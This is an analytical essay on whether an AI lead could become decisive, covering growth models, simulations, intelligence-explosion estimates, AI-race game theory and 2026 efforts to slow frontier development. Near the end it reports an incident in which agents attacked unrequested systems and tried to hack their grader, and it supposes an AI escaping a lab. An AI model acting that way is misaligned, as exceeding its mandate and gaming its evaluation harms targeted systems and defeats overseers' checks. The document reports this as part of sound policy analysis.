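The smaller economy is always exactly five years behind, since it reaches an output of 2 in year 5 and then follows the larger economy's path. But the gap in output between them keeps growing. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 5, so the equation must stop applying before then. If output levelled off at some physical limit, the smaller economy would reach that limit five years later and the lead would disappear.

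The larger country could prevent this by using those years to take something its rival couldn't get back. Davidson suggests resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. He thinks seizing them could make a dominant country's position permanent, but would make a country dominant only if a modest lead were enough to take nearly everything.

### Trade and copying

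Countries that trade with each other grow partly as one economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of each country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other three-quarters traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output for Davidson's argument to work. He thinks the United States could reach that share by leading in AI, and points out that it and its allies together already produce more than half.

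No country makes everything it needs, either. The United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson accepts that ending trade suddenly could sharply cut every country's output, perhaps to a third of its previous level. But a country that started with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and it could withdraw from trade gradually instead.

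He finds copying a much stronger objection. The leader has to make each discovery itself, while its rivals can buy the product and take it apart. The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. An American AI company would earn a lot by telling a German factory how to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. The US government could forbid such sales, but this would make the United States poorer in the short run, and Chinese companies might win the customers instead.

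Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is a group of allies that extends today's controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. The allies would have to trust each other, because a majority of the group could later outgrow the minority in the same way.

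Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has argued that even gradual AI progress could give someone a decisive advantage, thinks Davidson overestimates how much copying would help rivals catch up. Engineers take months to take a product apart and learn to make it. If the leader's technology were advancing 100 times faster than normal, it would make 50 years of normal progress in the six months a rival might need to copy a product. Leaks would also become rarer once AI systems did the secret work, because spies would have no employees to recruit.

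Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying as well as inventing. If AI made copying ten times faster, the same product would be five years out of date instead of fifty. They came to agree that the outcome depends on how good the follower's AI is and how quickly the leader can turn better AI into factories and robots. Davidson accepted that a country could outgrow the rest if it gained most of the world's useful physical capital within about six months, but he was less confident that factories could multiply that fast. Today's followers use AI that is only months behind the best, which favours Davidson's view unless a lag of a few months comes to mean a much larger gap in ability.

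### Three loops in one model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models how a lead in AI might grow or shrink. The title is Sytsma's term for an economic lead that reinforces itself until a rival can no longer close the gap. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it doesn't require military power or a sudden leap in technology.

The model has a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, in deployment (how widely each uses AI) and in hardware. Three loops can widen these gaps:

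- Better AI speeds up research into still better AI.
- Wider use teaches developers how to improve their AI, and better AI encourages wider use.
- Income from AI pays for more hardware, which allows wider use and therefore more learning.

Other forces, such as copying, shrink the gaps. Each year, the technology gap changes by λx times its current size plus β times the deployment gap. A technology lead shrinks on its own if λx is negative and grows on its own if it is positive. The deployment gap changes by ρ times the technology gap plus λz times its own current size. The hardware gap changes by μ times the income gap plus λh times its own current size. The model measures all gaps on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps represent equal percentage differences.

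| Symbol | What it measures | Range tried | "Stable gap" case |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | How a technology lead affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.15 |
| λz | How fast a deployment lead fades | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.15 |
| λh | How fast a hardware lead fades | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.15 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
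| μ | How much additional income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.05 |

If λx is positive, the first loop is enough to make the lead grow. If it is negative, the lead can still grow through one of the other two loops. With plentiful hardware, this happens when βρ > λxλz, meaning that the product of the two effects linking technology and use exceeds the product of the two rates of fading.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use AI more widely until it has more chips, so reinvestment takes the place of ρ. The lead then grows when βμ > λx(λh + μ). The left side is learning from use multiplied by reinvestment. The right side is the rate at which the technology lead fades multiplied by the rate at which the hardware lead fades after reinvestment has offset part of the loss.

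Sytsma's "stable gap" case, one of several illustrative cases, shows how much the supply of chips can matter. With plentiful chips, βρ (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08) exceeds λxλz (0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225), so the lead grows. A technology lead of 1 supports a deployment lead of 0.4 / 0.15, or about 2.7, which supports a larger technology lead of 2.7 × 0.2 / 0.15, or about 3.6.

With scarce chips, βμ is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which is less than λx(λh + μ) = −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015, so the lead shrinks. A technology lead of 1 now supports a hardware lead of only 0.5, which supports a technology lead of about 0.67. But about half of the lead would remain after 30 years, so a government looking at the first ten years could easily mistake it for a permanent one.

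A leader that starts with plentiful chips may eventually run short. In this example, its use of AI outgrows its hardware, and the lead stops growing. Sytsma finds this typical of runs that start with the learning loop. Once chips run short, the lead keeps growing only if reinvestment is strong enough to satisfy the second condition.

Both of these loops look weaker in practice than the upper end of Sytsma's ranges. Claude has gained on ChatGPT despite having far fewer users to learn from. AI companies also pay for much of their hardware with investors' money rather than income, so a follower with patient investors or government backing can buy chips before it earns enough to afford them.

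### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. The leader began with a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly to differences in productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

In 20 to 24 percent of runs, depending on the settings, conditions favoured convergence, so the lead would eventually fade. The income gap reached 100-fold within 20 years in 39 percent of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62 percent with a two-year head start and fast investment. To open such a gap from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

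In the remaining runs, the lead met the model's test for growth but didn't reach 100-fold. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs averaged only about 30 percent more than the follower's. A lead can therefore be mathematically self-reinforcing and still be modest for decades, which leaves plenty of time for something outside the model to end it.

Self-improving research was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached 100-fold, and those runs took about ten years on average to get there. Reinvestment in hardware drove nearly all the rest. Only two runs got there through the learning loop alone.

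These percentages depend on the values Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in more than 60 percent of runs. Those runs assumed that a technology lead reinforces itself, which is what the race view and the long-process view disagree about. The upper limit of 0.50 is based on the assumptions that automating AI research would make software improve four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter to the economy, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the gain after rivals had copied the rest.

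Splitting the runs by this assumption is more informative. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (nearly four in five) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 (about one in twenty) reached that gap, and more than half converged. Someone who gave self-reinforcing research a 10 percent chance would expect a 100-fold gap about 13 percent of the time, if they accepted all of Sytsma's other ranges. They might not accept them, since no evidence supports the ranges for β and ρ.

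### Intervening after the lead has grown

Sytsma also tested policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the infrastructure to run them. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

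| Policy | With self-improving research | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |

Denial works much better without self-improving research because the other two loops need chips, though the results for this case come from only about 80 runs. With self-improving research, a technology lead can grow even if the leader stops expanding its use of AI. Medium denial lowers λx by only 0.04, so if λx starts at 0.30, it falls to 0.26 and the lead keeps growing. The 6 percent result therefore depends largely on Sytsma's guess about how far policy could slow research. A policy that cut λx by 0.30 would do far better, but nobody knows whether such a policy exists.

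Acting earlier also helped. When research improved itself, strong denial by the follower prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it began while the income gap was still small. This assumes that the follower has something to deny the leader. A follower that controlled an essential step in chipmaking might be able to deny the leader chips, but one that bought its own chips from the leader could not.

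The model leaves out several things that could change the result. It assumes that AI can completely replace human workers, that AI does what its owners want and that the two economies don't trade goods. It also keeps the strength of copying constant, however far behind the follower is. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, a lead that grew without limit in the model could instead level off at a very large size.

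### Whether software could improve itself fast enough

Self-improving research produces most of the model's extreme outcomes, so whether it is possible matters a great deal. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out a condition for what they call a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems do all the research, and better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Those researchers improve the software again, but each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

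Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes six months, the number of chips stays fixed and nothing else limits progress.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
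| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 1.9 | 6 months | 4.3 months | 3.1 months | 2.2 months |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. It concludes that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but warns that the data are limited. Where r falls in that range matters a lot for a rival, because at 1.9 software improves more than twice as fast by its fourth doubling as it did at first, while at 1.2 the pace takes six doublings to double.

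A more serious objection is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily researchers' work can replace computing power at leading AI companies. In their basic model, it can do so easily, so adding many AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. Their second model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and there, adding researchers without adding chips gives almost no benefit.

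The two models use the same limited data but produce opposite results. Which result is right depends on whether experiments on small AI models can show what will work on large ones. If they can, AI researchers can run many tests that each use little compute. But if only full-sized tests are reliable, the leader needs more chips to go faster and can't pull ahead of its rivals through software alone.

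People could also remain a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only people can do so far. Making AI cheaper then helps less and less unless AI also learns to do more of the tasks that still need people.

Even a real intelligence explosion might not last. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to speed up some parts of training models more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". For example, if two steps each account for half the cost of training a model and AI makes one of them free, the cost halves and then stops falling. A spurt could still give one company a large lead for a while. Once it ended, rivals could catch up by going through the same spurt, unless the leader had used the time to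 gain a more lasting advantage.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration. They multiply three numbers: how much progress in algorithms comes from more research effort, how much that effort increases when AI improves, and how much AI improves when algorithms do. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is more than 1. They put the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second has to be more than 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, for acceleration to sustain itself.

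Reaching the threshold would require each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model ability to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so research at Anthropic would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over that period. Anthropic's staff reported that by spring 2026 AI made them about four times as productive, or about 9 percent more productive per point.

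The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the loop is probably even further below the threshold. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

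They also think this is more likely to happen first in tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Improvement in those tasks could speed up without making AI much better at running a hospital. A country might then pull far ahead in software while its economy grew at an ordinary pace, and the lead would not show up in Sytsma's income gap.

### Evidence from inside the companies

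The most detailed public account of AI speeding up AI research is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code.

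The fourfold estimate comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, and the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. People judge such gains poorly, as METR's trial with programmers showed.

In one test, Claude had to make a program for training a small AI model run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. This is strong evidence that AI can do well-defined research tasks, but people chose the task and decided how to score it.

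Evidence on Claude's research judgement is weaker. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's actual next step 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

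People still choose the goals and judge which results to trust. Anthropic reports that checking Claude's code has become a new bottleneck. It argues that research could keep speeding up even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, because most progress comes from many small improvements. This argument is plausible, but it describes faster research under human direction rather than AI that builds its own successor.

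Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It says AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's account of the report, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

The following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, which can matter without speeding up the overall trend. If improvements are getting harder to find, a lab may need more help from AI just to keep its old pace.

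Measurements of the models don't settle whether progress is speeding up. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models started a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speedup as of August 2026, according to IFP, an American think tank. An independent index is better evidence about the industry as a whole, but it could miss a speedup at a single company, especially one that had kept its newest models private.

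### Forecasts

People often confuse forecasts of when AI will automate its own research with forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI can do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, but adds that full automation might only keep progress on its current trend.

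People asked directly about acceleration have been more doubtful. In an August 2025 METR study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that a combined measure of computing and better algorithms would grow three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave it 8 percent. Both estimates predate the much stronger coding models of 2026, so the same people might well give higher numbers today.

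The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has since changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

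AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for Patel's change of mind. A computer can fully check a proof, so a model can try many approaches and learn from each failure. Much of AI research is similar, since a computer can measure whether a program runs faster. It is less similar when the only reliable test of an idea is to train a very large model, which takes months and many chips.

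## How the expected length of a race changes risk-taking

A company has to decide how careful to be before anyone knows whether Patel's forecast or Erdil's is closer to the truth. If it spends three months testing a model for dangerous behaviour, it releases the model three months later, and a less careful rival may release one first. When the prize goes to the fastest, each company has a reason to cut its testing, even if all of them would prefer that everyone tested properly.

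In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model an AI race as a single contest. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The danger grows with the number of teams and with their enmity. It also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that can see it is slightly behind knows how much safety to give up to catch up.

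In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri model the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. Weak teams stay out because they would probably spend the money and lose, so only a few compete. An intermediate prize, such as a profitable product that falls short of AGI, makes it more likely that some team reaches AGI, and so makes public control more urgent. Naudé and Dimitri suggest taxing AI and using government purchases to encourage cooperation.

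### A race with a variable length

The main variable in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) is the length of the race, which neither earlier model varies. Two teams must each complete W steps of development. In every round they share a benefit b from selling what they have built so far, and the faster team gets the larger share. The first team to finish wins a prize B, which the teams split if they tie.

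A safe team pays a cost c in every round and moves at speed 1, so it finishes in W rounds. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s, so it finishes in W/s rounds, but it may be caught in any round and lose that round's income. If it ignores safety throughout, it also has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

Han and colleagues simulate 100 teams that compete in pairs and tend to imitate the more successful ones. Some teams are always safe, some are never safe, and some are conditionally safe, meaning that they start safe and then copy their rival's choice from the previous round. Roughly, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the alternative against a rival who is equally likely to be using either.

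In most of the examples, the prize B is 10,000, sales bring in b = 4 per round, c is 1 and s is 1.5. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the 4 from sales. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and the teams compete mainly for sales.

### Short races

Two safe teams in a 100-round race win 5,000 each, or 50 per round. An unsafe team racing a safe one wins the whole 10,000 in about 67 rounds, or 150 per round. Two unsafe teams split the prize after about 67 rounds, earning 75 each per round. Each unsafe team's figure must still be multiplied by 1 − p, its chance of avoiding disaster. The table omits sales and the cost of precautions, which are small by comparison.

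| Average prize per round | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe team, 20% risk of disaster | 120 | 60 |
| Unsafe team, 60% risk | 60 | 30 |
| Unsafe team, 70% risk | 45 | 22.5 |
| Unsafe team, 90% risk | 15 | 7.5 |

Both teams do better if both are safe when 50 is greater than 75 × (1 − p), which means the risk p is above one third. More generally, if skipping safety makes a team s times as fast, the condition is p > 1 − 1/s.

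Safety spreads only at a much higher risk. Against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe team's average payoff is 25 and an unsafe team's is 112.5 × (1 − p), where p is the risk. The safe team has the higher payoff only if the risk is above 78 percent, or in general if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

When the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent, the teams end up acting unsafely, although they would all earn more if they all acted safely. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and argue that regulation helps there. Above 78 percent, fear of disaster keeps teams safe without rules. Below 33 percent, the teams earn more by rushing, and in the model a rule against rushing would leave them worse off.

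Within the dilemma zone, teams cut corners for different reasons depending on the risk. Below a risk of about 67 percent, a team earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does. At 60 percent, for example, even a trustworthy promise from the rival wouldn't make it slow down, so somebody has to make rushing unprofitable. Above 67 percent, a team earns more by staying safe if its rival does too (50 against 45 at a risk of 70 percent), and it cuts corners only because it fears the rival will. In that case, inspectors who could prove that both teams were being careful might be enough to keep them safe.

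Occasionally catching unsafe teams hardly helps in a short race, because a caught team loses one round's sales but can still win the prize. Copying the rival doesn't help either, because an unsafe team gains its lead in the first round and the conditionally safe team copying it never catches up. Han and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of development is what matters in a short race.

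More competitors make the problem worse. With five teams instead of two, safety spreads only if the risk is above 94 percent, even though it is still better for everyone once the risk passes 33 percent. A single unsafe team is enough to win the race, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

### Long races

When the race takes a million rounds, safe and conditionally safe teams usually come to dominate. A team that cuts corners gains little from a distant prize, and its rival has plenty of time to start cutting corners too.

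Han and colleagues also find cases in which teams would earn more if they all took more risk. Suppose an unsafe team has a 20 percent risk of disaster and a 50 percent chance of being caught in each round. Two safe teams each earn 1 per round, which is half the sales minus the cost of precautions. Two unsafe teams would each earn 1.2 on average, after allowing for disasters and for rounds in which one or both are caught. Yet safe behaviour spreads, because an unsafe team that is caught loses its sales to a safe rival. In such cases Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring and more risk-taking.

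This result depends heavily on how much safety costs. In the example, precautions take half of each team's income from sales. If the cost of safety, c, were 0.2 instead of 1, each of two safe teams would earn 1.8, more than each of two unsafe teams would earn at any level of risk, so there would be no reason to encourage carelessness. The example suits a product with expensive paperwork and modest dangers better than it suits an AI system that might escape its developer's control.

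### Unequal connections

In the original model, every team is equally likely to race every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the teams in networks, where each competes with and learns from its neighbours. A regular grid, in which every team has the same number of neighbours, changes almost nothing. A network with a few highly connected teams and many poorly connected ones reduces unsafe behaviour in both short and long races, especially if a team's neighbours tend to be connected to each other.

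Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore focus on a few influential participants, and that others would follow. This is encouraging for the wider AI industry, in which thousands of firms build on a few companies' models. It may not help much at the frontier, where the few leading companies all compete directly, as in the original model. The teams in these networks also differ only in their connections, so none of them starts ahead or has more chips.

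### Harm to outsiders and an uncertain finish

The most serious problem with the 33 percent threshold is that it counts only the racers' gains and losses. Han and colleagues test a version in which a disaster also harms the safe rival, but this makes little difference in a short race because a team that has already lost the prize has little left to lose. People outside the race, however, can lose a great deal from an AI disaster. If they lose nine times the value of the prize, rushing is worse overall whenever the risk is above 3.3 percent. The teams' own incentives stay the same, so they still rush at any risk up to 78 percent. The dilemma then covers risks from 3.3 to 78 percent, which includes most of the risks that anyone seriously discusses.

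Han and colleagues also measure income per round, so two unsafe teams that finish in 67 rounds count as 50 percent better off than two safe teams that take 100, although both pairs share the same 10,000. If we compared total winnings instead, two safe teams would do better at almost any level of risk. Finishing earlier has some value, for example to people whose disease an advanced AI could help cure, but there is no particular reason for that value to rise in proportion to speed.

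The model also fixes the size of the prize, although the race view and the long-process view disagree about how large it is. If rivals match the winner within months, the prize may be a brief period of higher profits. With a prize of 200 instead of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds offers only 2 per round, less than the 4 from sales. So a race that lasts only a few years can still give teams some of the incentives of a long one if they don't expect the winner to keep its advantage.

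Finally, the teams in the model know how long the race is, but real companies don't. If the teams see a 10 percent chance of a 100-round race and a 90 percent chance of a million-round race, the prize is worth about 10 per round on average. With a disaster risk of 60 percent and a 10 percent chance of being caught in each round, two safe teams earn about 6 each and two unsafe teams earn 3.8 each. If only one team is unsafe, it earns 6.9 and the safe team earns 0.8. Each team therefore earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does, so they are back in the dilemma even though the race will probably be long.

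If the model is roughly right about what companies care about, even a small chance of a short race could make them behave as though they were in one. Han and colleagues recognise that talk about how close AGI is may change developers' behaviour. They add that unsafe behaviour could lengthen the race if enough of it were detected. The model leaves out this effect, which would give developers another reason to be careful.

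### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures by the next day, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. They wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, because competition discourages any one company or country from doing so alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

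The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and an unusual number of senior researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a tally from that evening showing that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. These shares are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn.

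Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The short race at 60 percent risk has the same problem. The dilemma also helps explain why people who run the race were asking others to restrain it. In September, Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed how much is at stake, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

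Some companies had already slowed down temporarily by then. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his own change of mind. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worries that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

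He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three parts:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately.
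- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators are the part that matters most to the other two, because a company that can't see whether its rivals are being careful has to guess.

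Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leader gains if all the companies agree to keep their current positions. This is a good argument for having a government regulate the industry, but a much weaker one against slowing down. Amodei also wants governments to require other companies to accept evaluators.

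### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects its weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects including alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

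The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. The postponement is so much shorter than the delay because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. A company that keeps improving its methods can start the later training run with better ones and make up most of the lost time.

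The estimate leaves out some possible benefits of the delay. If better security stopped a rival from stealing the model, Anthropic might keep months of its lead, and a better-aligned model could be safer even if it arrived on almost the same date. But a few days is still far less than the extra year or two Amodei wanted.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days between finishing a significantly more capable model and using it to improve future ones. This would slow the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment. Lifland's group estimated the effects of both waiting periods if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model to calculate the delay to superintelligence.

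| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

A waiting period causes more delay than postponing a single training run because it applies again with each new model. But Gould and Bostock note that researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. A 60-day wait would provide roughly a third of the one extra year that is the shorter of Amodei's two targets. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, which has wide uncertainty, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

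Critics of the 14-day wait mostly object that it is too short. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow down to 50. After seeing the 14-day offer, Häggström changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), and he thinks the driver needs to stop.

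In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He proposes American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how far AI could improve itself without human involvement. A law could hold every American company to the same pace, which a voluntary delay cannot do, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

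### Talks between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

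*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

On 10 November, before a planned meeting between the US and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that in the talks the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. They would also keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the plans included no commitment to slow AI development.

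An incident channel is still useful. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American networks, a quick call might stop Washington from mistaking the accident for an act of war. Shared testing methods could make precautions easier for both sides. But neither measure changes the reward for finishing first, so under Han and colleagues' model the incentive to rush remains. Limits on speed would require each country to be able to check what the other was doing. The talks could be a first step towards that if they lasted long enough for each side to learn how the other tests its models.

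### Spending a lead on safety

A company that is ahead can use some of its lead to be careful and still finish first. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The follower can win only if its safety level is more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the follower considers the leader's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1), it will take any chance of winning, so the leader must keep its safety level at or below 0.3 to stay ahead. If the follower considers that victory half as bad as a disaster (e = 0.5), the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, because the follower would rather let a careful leader win than win recklessly itself. In general, the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

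Halving the enmity therefore reduces risk-taking as much as doubling the lead. This is a reason to value talks between Washington and Beijing that make each side less afraid of the other's success, even if they never produce an agreement to limit the pace of AI development.

How much of its lead a company can give up also depends on which rival is closest. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over China. If the American companies agreed to slow down together, they could give up much more of their shared lead over Chinese companies without falling behind one another. Amodei's plan relies on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of slowing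 China down.

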